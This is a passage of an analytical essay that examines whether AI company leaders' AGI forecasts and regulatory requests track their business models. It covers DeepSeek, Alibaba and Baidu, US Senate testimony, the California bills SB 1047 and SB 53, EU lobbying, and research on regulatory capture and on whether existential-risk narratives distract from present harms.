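The title of Dina (2026), *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, alludes to LeCun's frequent comparison of machines with children. A teenager can learn to drive with about ten hours of practice, while machines need vastly more. Sutskever brought up this example with Patel, but thought evolution might explain most of the teenager's advantage, since our ancestors needed good vision for millions of years and he remembered recognising cars perfectly well at the age of five. He thought mathematics and programming were better examples, because evolution can't have prepared anyone for them and people still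 learn them from far less data than a model needs. Sutskever and LeCun agree that machines learn badly compared with people, but Sutskever's version of the argument doesn't require AI to start with the physical world.

Other researchers have made the same move as LeCun. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models.

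LeCun has plenty to gain from persuading people of his views on AI. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, points out that LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own approach in June 2026 when he warned that AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* reports that he gave xAI that label because its founding team had left. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that in October he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded". An investor who accepted all this would have good reason to move money from Anthropic or xAI to AMI.

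But LeCun had made the same case against language models at Meta, where it was awkward for his employer, so his view can't have come from the fundraising. Whether he is right depends on what "dead end" means. If it means that language models will soon stop improving, the past year is strong evidence against him. It could also mean that they will never cope with the physical world, which is the only claim AMI needs to be true, and a model that can do days of research but can't load a dishwasher doesn't refute it.

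### What the investors were buying

Someone who believes that scaling leads to AGI has little reason to back a newcomer that has only a few billion dollars, because OpenAI and Anthropic can scale far more. A new laboratory must either give investors a reason to think the leaders will fail or raise enough money to compete with them at scaling. Sutskever and LeCun offered such a reason. Musk could raise enough money, and his argument that computing power will bring AGI soon suits a company that has a lot of it. Each founder's belief makes his own company look like a good investment, but only Musk's belief requires AGI to be near.

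The investors in SSI accepted a long wait. A typical venture fund has to return its money after about ten years, and two-thirds of Sutskever's range of dates falls later than that. But the investors could sell their shares long before then, and the date matters less when the company's valuation rises sixfold in seven months.

A weaker form of the fundraising explanation is still possible. Musk predicted AGI soonest and raised the most money, while LeCun rejected the industry's main method and raised the least of the three. But scaling is the most expensive strategy, so Musk would have needed more money whatever date he predicted. This comparison also includes only founders who raised money. Others may have told investors that AGI was 20 years away and raised nothing.

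It is also possible that investors paid little attention to the beliefs. LeCun had won a Turing Award, Sutskever had helped create AlexNet, and Musk had made earlier shareholders very rich. When Jensen Huang explained Nvidia's investment in SSI, he praised Sutskever's past breakthroughs and said he was excited to see what new ones SSI would discover. He didn't mention when superintelligence would arrive.

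## DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies

Like Sutskever, Liang Wenfeng set out to build AGI with almost nothing to sell, but he started with money from his own hedge fund. His company, DeepSeek, had no outside investors until 2026. It operates under the Chinese government and has fewer good chips than the American laboratories. Alibaba and Baidu, two established Chinese internet companies, operate under the same government and chip shortage but earn their money in other ways. If beliefs about AGI follow business only in Silicon Valley, they should not do so at these three companies.

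### AGI on a hedge fund's money

Liang's fund, High-Flyer, chooses its trades by computer. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, it invested 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) in a cluster of roughly 10,000 Nvidia chips. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), a May 2023 interview, Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few of the chips. He said of DeepSeek, which he had just named, "We're going to do AGI." DeepSeek would do research and leave applications to others. When asked for a commercial reason, he said he probably couldn't find one, because basic research wasn't profitable.

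He also said that true believers in AI buy chips in bulk, while speculators rent them for a short time. By that test, he was a believer before there was a boom to profit from, as selection predicts. But he pointed out that old Nvidia chips kept much of their value, which made the purchase less risky than it sounds.

In July 2024 Liang told the same interviewer that AGI could take "two, five, or ten years" and would come in our lifetimes, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. That range is too wide to be very useful as a forecast. DeepSeek wasn't raising money, so Liang didn't need to impress investors with a shorter timeline, but he did need to recruit researchers, and he said the best of them are drawn to the hardest problems. Mark Zuckerberg had given a similar reason for announcing Meta's AGI goal that January.

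In the same interview, Liang said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the American ban on shipping advanced chips to China.

### Fifty billion yuan and no date

Within two years, DeepSeek was spending far more than it earned. According to figures from The Information cited in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026), it spent about 11 billion yuan on chips, servers and other AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 1.2 billion in all of 2025. The 2026 spending was about 23 times its revenue for those seven months, which was 475 million yuan.

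In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, worth more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang put in 20 billion yuan and the internet company Tencent 10 billion. Sinocism (2026) translates a Chinese article that describes the round as breaking his principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that DeepSeek had rejected outside capital for years.

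The reversal was smaller than that, because Liang seems to have objected more to the conditions that came with outside money than to the money itself. In 2023 he said he was already talking to possible funders, but that venture capitalists wanted products quickly and a way to get their money out. In 2024 he ruled out raising money, but only in the short term. The investors of 2026 accepted terms that address his complaints. Most of them hold their stakes through a partnership that Liang controls, have no votes, and can't sell for five years.

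His own contribution is evidence of what he believes, because it came to more than a sixth of the $16.7 billion that Bloomberg estimated he was worth before the round. He still owns most of the company, so he was partly paying himself, but DeepSeek will spend much of that money on computing, and he can't get it back if the research fails.

Liang's remarks to the investors are unusually well documented because someone leaked a transcript of the four-hour meeting, though he hasn't confirmed it. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because posts about his remarks frustrated him. This suggests that some of the transcript is genuine, although posts based on a forgery might also have frustrated him.

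Investors at this meeting twice asked Liang when researchers would solve continual learning, meaning AI that goes on learning after its training ends. He thought AGI would follow easily once they did. In the version translated by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, he gave no date and said that nobody in the world had found a method that really worked. If fundraising produces short timelines, we would expect him to have given one here. He also told the investors, who were about to buy shares in an AI company, "I absolutely don't believe large-model companies can take most of the profit." He expected three or four Chinese companies to end up in a price war.

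Someone who talked about AGI only to raise money probably would not have said this. But thin margins would hurt DeepSeek less than its rivals, since its main strength is making models cheaply. The company was also turning investors away, so Liang risked little by being frank.

Some of what Liang said did change with DeepSeek's finances. In 2024 he said that more investment doesn't produce more innovation. In 2026, while raising money for computing, he said he could see no ceiling to scaling up language models. SSI also began to speak favorably about scaling after Nvidia offered it more computing. Liang's two remarks are compatible, though, and he was already optimistic about scaling in 2024. What he said about commerce changed much more. He told the investors that DeepSeek must make money to survive, and that if technical progress stopped, it could support itself by selling access to its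 models.

The aim of building AGI stayed the same. Liang also told investors that AI would speed up its own development, so progress might become non-linear. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the same belief, which sceptics in the United States tend to attribute to the companies' wish to sell shares. Liang described it as what many people at DeepSeek really think. He too was speaking to investors, so the leak doesn't show what he says when none are present. But he was repeating in a closed meeting what he had told the public three years earlier, when he had no investors to please.

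By October 2026 DeepSeek had resumed its second funding round, which investors had reportedly oversubscribed at 100 billion yuan. It also planned to list in Shanghai in 2027, according to 孔 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*.

### Alibaba's road to superintelligence

Alibaba sells goods online and rents out computing power, and it could pay for AI from its own business. In February 2025 it announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten, as Fortune (2025) reported. Alibaba had just reported quarterly revenue of 280 billion yuan. At that rate, the plan would take about 11% of its revenue.

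That September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that AGI was only the starting point and superintelligence was the end goal. In Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he defines AGI as AI that should free people from 80% of routine work, and superintelligence as AI that would surpass human intelligence and produce "super scientists" and "super engineers". TechNode (2025) outlines the route in three stages: general intelligence, then systems that act on their own, then systems that improve themselves.

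Wu raised the spending plan in the same speech. He also predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world, and that by 2032 Alibaba's data centres would use ten times as much energy as in 2022. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models, which Wu called the "Android of the AI era". Google gives away Android and earns money from what people do with it, and Alibaba can earn money from Qwen if its users rent Alibaba's computers. Alibaba would benefit greatly from the future Wu forecast, in which self-improving machines need enormous computing power and it is one of a handful of companies supplying it.

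Six weeks later Wu said that AGI was now a reality and no longer just a concept, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025). In September he had described a path from today's AI agents to AGI, and nothing obvious happened in those six weeks to complete that path. He seems to have relabelled his second stage, in which AI acts on its own, as AGI. Like Jensen Huang's declarations that AGI has arrived, Wu's claim suits a company that sells computing.

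The need for capital explains little here, but shareholders may still have mattered. Yicai's *Alibaba’s Stock Jumps After Chinese Tech Titan Shares AI Advances* reports that Alibaba's shares rose 9.2% in Hong Kong on the day of the September speech. Investors also learned that day about a new model and the higher spending, so the rise can't be credited to Wu's talk of superintelligence. Wu had announced most of the spending seven months earlier. He could have been justifying that decision after the fact, or explaining the belief that led to it.

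### Baidu's ten years

Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, told a Paris conference in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. He defined it as AI as smart as a human, and said that the best models were far from that and nobody knew how to get there, according to NBC Bay Area. His reasoning supports great uncertainty more than a long wait, because people who don't know what is missing can't know that finding it will take ten years.

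Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, had already accumulated 200 million users, according to Geospatial World. Li was promoting what he called an application-driven approach. He said American and European companies were trying to build the most powerful model, while Chinese companies concentrated on uses for models. He also complained that no AI app had yet reached hundreds of millions of daily users, as Instagram had. The view that AGI was distant suited this pitch, because it gave developers no reason to wait for better models.

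Li doesn't appear to have given a new date since, even though AI has advanced far beyond the models he was describing. His emphasis on applications has hardly changed either. In an interview for TIME (Campbell, 2026), he contrasted China's interest in applications with an American "Manhattan Project" approach to AGI. In May 2026, he told developers to turn from foundation models to practical applications and to measure success by the number of agents in daily use, according to Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026).

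In November, Baidu's CEO warned that AI could be a bubble if it didn't raise profits for the businesses that use it. AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026) reports that he divided the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argued that the value must come from applications. Baidu's own applications include robotaxis and digital humans. Arvind Krishna of IBM makes nearly the same argument for business software.

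But Baidu also trains large models and sells cloud computing, so Li and Wu could each have given the other's speech. When a company has several lines of business, more than one belief about AGI can suit its interests, so its business model only narrows down what its chief executive is likely to say.

### One government, three messages

Li's message also suits Beijing. He has written in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI will drive the country's "new productive forces", an official phrase. Jiang describes him in *Baidu founder Robin Li casts AI as the driver* as lining up with the government's "AI Plus" campaign to spread AI through the economy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for making AI accessible to all and fully using what it can already do, according to Geopolitechs. Robin Li had said much the same in Paris in May 2024, but the government had already announced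 AI Plus that March.

But state priorities can't explain why the companies differ. In May 2024 Li put AGI more than ten years away, and in July Liang said it might take two. Both worked under the same government and had much the same public evidence about AI. Liang had founded a company to build AGI, while Li was looking for the next popular app. That difference explains their forecasts better than state priorities do.

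The state probably has more influence over the goals these companies share. In June 2026 the Shanghai stock exchange published rules that let unprofitable AI companies list. 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) reports that a company must have made a breakthrough in core technology or be leading a national AI project, and must have at least one model in large-scale use. It must also disclose its user numbers and its models' download rankings. These conditions reward technical leadership, service to national goals and wide use, so a company that wants to list has good reason to talk about all three. None of the conditions concerns how close a company is to AGI.

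DeepSeek's finances show the same influence. A national AI fund put only 1 billion yuan into the first round, a tenth of Tencent's contribution, but it received voting rights and Tencent did not. In the leaked transcript, Liang insisted that "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* interprets this to mean that nobody would rescue DeepSeek if it failed, and suggests he was reassuring investors that he would be careful with money. It also reports that he buys Huawei's chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. Building that industry is a state priority, but DeepSeek would want it anyway because American export controls can cut it off from Nvidia.

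Chinese companies other than DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI. The model developer Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in early 2026. Soon afterwards, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, the speakers included Zhipu's founder, the head of the start-up Moonshot AI, and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent. One of the speakers had previously worked at OpenAI. The speakers' companies compete with one another and make money in different ways, so their common interest in AGI looks more like a shared professional outlook than the product of any one business model.

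### Less talk of catastrophe

These Chinese executives say much less about catastrophe than Dario Amodei, Sam Altman or Elon Musk. DeepSeek's mission statement describes exploring AGI with curiosity and doesn't mention safety, as ChinaTalk's translators noticed in 2024. The dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting. Wu's main claims about superintelligence were about its benefits. Li said in Paris that he feared AI wasn't improving fast enough.

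The contrast depends partly on which Americans one chooses. Huang, Krishna and Yann LeCun also dismiss or ignore the danger of extinction, and an American founder might not raise it in a meeting with investors either. The executives who warn most come from a few companies, and several founders of those companies feared AI before they had anything to sell. DeepSeek recruits from different circles. Liang said in 2024 that everyone on the team behind its V2 model came from within China, and that most were recent graduates or still finishing their doctorates. If warnings spread through friendships and shared employers, people at a laboratory staffed this way would hear fewer of them.

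Their business models are another possible explanation. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, and a company that does this while warning that such models may soon be catastrophic has to explain why it is giving them away. Zuckerberg began to voice such worries only months before Meta kept the weights of its best model private. ChinaTalk adds that companies that are behind have an interest in believing the race is far from over. If it is, the dangers are also less urgent.

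State pressure is harder to establish. Chinese executives who depend on the government for permission to list shares may not want to tell it that their product could kill everyone. But the government doesn't treat the risks of AI as a forbidden subject. In the same July 2025 speech, the premier called for countries to govern AI jointly so that it benefits humanity, and an executive who wanted to discuss the dangers could have quoted him. His government also published a global action plan.

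DeepSeek's prospectus should provide better evidence than Liang's interviews. The company planned to file it around the end of 2026, weeks after Anthropic told investors that some people feared AI could threaten humanity's existence. Both companies expect AI to help build its successors. If DeepSeek's lawyers list the chip shortage and the price war as risks but leave out losing control of such systems, the omission will be harder to attribute to the mood of a meeting.

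## What the companies told lawmakers

Executives who speak to lawmakers usually want a law or want to avoid one, so we can compare what they ask for with what they predict. Someone who expects a dangerous technology should favour rules that could deal with it, and favour them more strongly as its expected arrival gets closer.

### Five requests in the US Senate

| Witness | Prediction | Request |
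|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, May 2023 | AGI, possibly a long way off | Licences, safety tests and audits for the most capable models |
| Christina Montgomery, IBM, May 2023 | None about AGI | Rules for risky uses, and no new agency |
| Gary Marcus, critic of the industry, May 2023 | AGI in perhaps 50 years | A safety review before wide release, and an agency able to recall products |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, July 2023 | Within two to three years, AI that could help many more people carry out biological attacks | Compulsory safety tests before release |
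| Sam Altman, OpenAI, May 2025 | AGI soon, judging by his other statements that year | No government approval before release |

Altman's 2023 proposal had three parts, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). An agency would license any project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves and escape. Independent experts would check the results. Altman thought a computing-power threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as changing people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted to spare start-ups, researchers and open-source developers.

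Altman (2023) asked for less in the written version of his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, which suggested "licensing or registration requirements". Licensing lets an agency refuse permission, whereas registration may only show it who is building what. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of the time didn't need licences. The scheme was meant for when developers got closer to AGI, which he said might take a long time. The proposal would therefore have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023, though it would have applied to OpenAI before almost anyone else.

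Altman was calmer about the danger than one might expect. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence and guessed that he had meant the effect on jobs. Altman went on to discuss jobs. He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, as Jensen Huang later said of AI in radiology. When Marcus pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, Altman replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". He didn't mention extinction, although two weeks later he signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. His silence about extinction at the hearing is some evidence that he wasn't trying to frighten senators into creating a licensing agency.

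Marcus did not run a frontier AI company and thought AGI might be 50 years away, but he also wanted a new agency and a review of models before release. So people can ask for a licensing system without expecting AGI soon or having a market to protect.

Montgomery asked for rules on particular uses of AI, which IBM calls "precision regulation". This suited IBM, which she described as an enterprise company with no consumer platform. Such rules would apply mainly to the banks and hospitals that deploy AI, and IBM makes tools for testing and documenting AI systems. Hirono objected that people can ask the same model for a joke or for help with election fraud, so lawmakers would struggle to separate the two with rules based on use. Her objection is a good reason not to rely on such rules alone, whatever IBM's motive for proposing them.

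Amodei warned the Senate that in two to three years AI might "fill in all the missing pieces" for large-scale biological attacks, according to Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. Reuters reported that he said AI couldn't yet help build a biological weapon. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), he says the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". He also wanted the United States to secure its AI supply chains and help pay for testing, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023).

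Amodei's main request matched his prediction, since tests before release could catch a model that would help a terrorist. The prediction also held up fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. This was Anthropic's own assessment, and being unable to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one. But Amodei had predicted a substantial risk. He made that prediction when Anthropic had little revenue.

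### From licences to "disastrous"

On 8 May 2025, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked him about a European-style system in which companies would need the government's approval before releasing AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

The question was loaded, and Altman had never wanted licences for ordinary AI products. But his 2023 proposal would have required the most powerful models to pass tests before release, which is a form of prior approval. He had justified it by saying that AGI was approaching. By 2025 he thought AGI was much closer, and he had written in January that OpenAI knew how to build it. That forecast alone would have led him to ask for stronger rules, but he was asking for weaker ones.

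OpenAI's business explains the change better. The company had just raised a record sum from investors and its rivals had nearly caught up, so any delay would have hurt OpenAI more than in 2023. Politics explains the change about as well. In 2023, senators had been eager to offer Altman an agency to regulate AI, but Cruz opposed heavy regulation and the new president had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. DeepSeek had also alarmed Washington that January with a cheap and capable model. Altman might have sincerely concluded that losing to China was the greater danger. He might also have seen that the public had used OpenAI's models for two years without a catastrophe, although that is poor evidence about the much stronger models he had wanted the government to license.

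Some of what he told the Senate about OpenAI is also out of date. In 2023 he said OpenAI "wouldn't have an ad-based business model", and wrote that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025 and began testing ads in ChatGPT a few months later. Both statements may have been true when he made them, but the senators had no way to hold the company to either.

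### California's SB 1047

Most testimony concerns laws that nobody has written yet, so companies can easily sound supportive. With California's SB 1047, they had a specific text to respond to. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

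OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should be federal. The bill was milder than Altman's 2023 proposal, since it did not require a licence. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent, because Altman had made his proposal to the US Senate. But Congress had passed no such rules in the 15 months since, so in practice OpenAI was choosing no rules over state ones.

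Google and Meta also objected. Meta, which published its own models at the time, argued that the bill would discourage developers from doing so.

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It asked them to drop a proposed new regulator and to stop the state from penalising companies for poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. ControlAI criticises Anthropic's lobbying without mentioning that the company went on to support the amended bill. It contrasts the lobbying with Amodei's warning that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years, and with his calls for governments to create testing and auditing regimes.

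Anthropic argued for penalties after harm had occurred because nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. A regulator might have imposed useless ones, while a company facing an enormous lawsuit would have looked for ones that worked. This argument holds for accidents that a company can pay for. It is much weaker for the disasters Amodei warned about, because a company can't compensate anyone for a disaster that bankrupts it. Anthropic's request on enforcement therefore fitted its business better than it fitted its forecast.

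Musk said the bill was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. xAI's market position resembled OpenAI's, yet the two companies took opposite sides. Musk had been asking for AI regulation for years, which suggests that his support was sincere. But he was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, and a rule that slowed every frontier company would have hurt the leader most.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

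### SB 53 and the fight over state laws

A year later Newsom signed a less strict law, SB 53. The largest developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The law does not require them to pass a test before release. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed, saying it would formalise what the leading companies were already doing. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they followed the European code of practice or had agreed to federal testing.

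In the spring of 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. OpenAI had asked the White House to override state laws, and Altman told the Senate that it would be hard to comply with 50 different sets of rules. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, although it would have saved his company trouble. His position was consistent with Anthropic's forecast, given to the White House in March, that powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or 2027, long before a ten-year ban would have ended. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and lost funding over their AI laws, which a president can't repeal himself.

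Executives and companies also spent money on the dispute. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes candidates who favour strict state rules. Meta set up its own committees. These efforts were separate, although *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) treats them as one committee. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want safeguards on AI.

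Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money, so his donations aren't OpenAI's official policy. But he and Anthropic funded opposite sides of the same argument, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned of catastrophe. Anthropic's donation was small for a company of its wealth, though it risked annoying an administration with which the company was already in conflict. Birhane and colleagues report that Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. Months earlier he had supported SB 1047, and the government he helped elect has tried to stop states from passing such laws. He had many other reasons to support Trump, so the money shows at most that regulating AI wasn't his first priority.

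### Mistral and the European rules

A company can lobby against rules without mentioning AGI. In late 2023 the European Union was deciding whether its AI Act should place duties on the makers of general-purpose models or only on particular uses of AI. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for the models instead of binding duties. Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, had criticized the technology industry, but once he was involved with Mistral he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Two of the experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) independently brought up his case.

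The final law kept binding duties, with lighter ones for openly published models and the heaviest for models trained with the most computing power. Mistral's request was consistent with the scepticism of its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, since someone who thinks AGI can't be built has little reason to want rules against its risks. It was equally consistent with the interests of a small company that couldn't easily afford lawyers. Two months after the negotiators reached a deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended the company as Europe's independent alternative.

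A month after Altman asked the Senate to require licences for powerful AI models, TIME reported that OpenAI, too, had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the Paris Call

In July 2023 Amodei wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before anyone could release them. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under this draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). The draft would move the burden of proof from the company, where Amodei's 2023 proposal had put it, to the government. This is a large change because the company holds most of the evidence, and because Anthropic was about to tell investors that its ability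 to check its models might decline.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Amodei's 2025 objection had been to removing state laws with nothing federal to replace them, so he hadn't simply reversed his position. But safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic circulated it shortly before making its share prospectus public. Like Altman, Amodei was now making a more urgent forecast and a milder request. He may have settled for what he thought this Congress would pass, though that would explain a modest bill better than one weaker than the bill Congress already had.

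On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the agreement has no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Forecasts of AGI don't explain who signed, because Google's Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella had called claims of reaching it nonsensical. Google and Meta both depend on advertising revenue, but two companies are too few to show that this is why they didn't sign. Signing required so little that it is weak evidence of concern about AI, and Google and Meta may have declined only to stay close to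 Washington.

### Were the companies asking for rules only they could meet?

Fisher and Severini quote Marc Andreessen's warning about a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors". The warning fits the oldest theory of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971. In that theory, established companies support strict rules, such as licences, because newcomers find them harder to meet.

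If tests and audits cost $10 million per model, they would add 10% to the cost of a $100 million model but only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion one, giving the company with the larger budget an advantage. Altman's exemption for start-ups wouldn't remove that advantage, because a start-up trying to catch up would eventually have to cross the threshold. An agency that could refuse or delay a licence would add a risk that OpenAI, with its lawyers and contacts, could bear more easily than a start-up could.

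So Altman's proposal could have worked as Andreessen feared. But if large companies wanted such protection, they should have liked SB 1047, which applied only to models costing more than $100 million. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. By 2025 Altman was opposing federal approval too, which weakens the reply that the companies wanted a friendly federal agency rather than lawsuits from a state. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades and have more often taken advantage of existing rules.

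Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly. It requires a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a law that is too weak can count as well as one that is too strict. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with experts from government, research and civil society. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

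Most of these experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three mentioned that companies might use AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that this concern applied. One said that a company able to pay for a billion-dollar training run would hardly notice the cost of complying. The other thought AI companies hadn't yet made enough money to have a market worth protecting, a reason that no longer holds. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured by industry. The group was small, the researchers chose it partly for convenience, and its members gave their opinions before any major American law on frontier AI existed. Still, the following two years went mostly as they feared, with OpenAI helping to defeat a stricter bill and Anthropic helping to weaken one.

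The cases in which companies warned of disaster and then fought binding rules therefore count against Andreessen's theory, but they fit the other kind of capture, in which a company gains a reputation for caution and then uses its influence to keep the rules light. One of the experts worried that companies' voluntary safety policies, including Anthropic's, "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". The next year California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish similar policies. Another expert had predicted that large companies would want laws to copy their existing practices, because they could then avoid new costs while competitors had to adopt the same practices. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits that prediction well. It also fits a sincere belief that the practices are good, and publishing a safety policy does help outsiders judge it.

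Companies also have influence because lawmakers know less than they do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies for expertise, though these companies have their own interests. For example, at the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed. Altman said he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether anyone else was qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations. Nothing suggests that Altman planned this, and he would have known suitable people, but Kennedy had invited the head of a company to help choose its regulator.

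Warnings of extinction aren't the industry's usual argument, either. Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles about AI regulation, 75 of them from Reuters, for signs of capture and the arguments used to justify it. They found such arguments in 49 articles and sorted them into 11 groups. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15), then appeals to the national interest. None of the groups concerned extinction, even though the researchers deliberately included articles from around the 2023 British summit on AI safety, where catastrophic risk was a main subject.

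This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers were looking for ways people justify capture, so they may not have counted an executive who warned of extinction in order to ask for a law. The two people reading each article also identified exactly the same mechanisms of capture in only 21 of the 100 articles before discussing their differences. The figures give a rough idea of how companies argue against regulation, but they don't help much to explain why some companies ask for it.

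### Did talk of AGI distract from present harms?

Talk of extinction could also help companies by drawing attention away from harms AI already causes. The blog post *AGI Hype* argues this by comparing four outcomes. If AGI arrives, nobody can say how today's policies will affect the industry. If it doesn't, rules aimed at present-day AI would limit what companies can do with copyrighted work or opaque algorithms, while rules aimed at AGI would leave them free to make money. A company would therefore rather have lawmakers focus on AGI. The post acknowledges that this shows companies have an incentive to distract lawmakers, not that they intend to.

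The argument works only if attention to one danger reduces attention to another. A commenter on the post objected that many current harms come from the same causes that would make AGI dangerous, so one law could address both. For example, audits for bias and for dangerous abilities both require a company to open its models to outsiders. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the critics' claim that talk of extinction produced the hype and investment, suggesting that ChatGPT could have produced the investment first and the fear could have followed. The paper also finds that companies show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

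Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States but some in Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

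The headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, which most participants in every group considered more likely. In the second experiment, though, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This effect narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

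That is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines crowd out other worries, but it tells us less about legislatures. A survey respondent can rate every risk as high, but a committee that spends an afternoon on AGI has less time for copyright. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of repetition.

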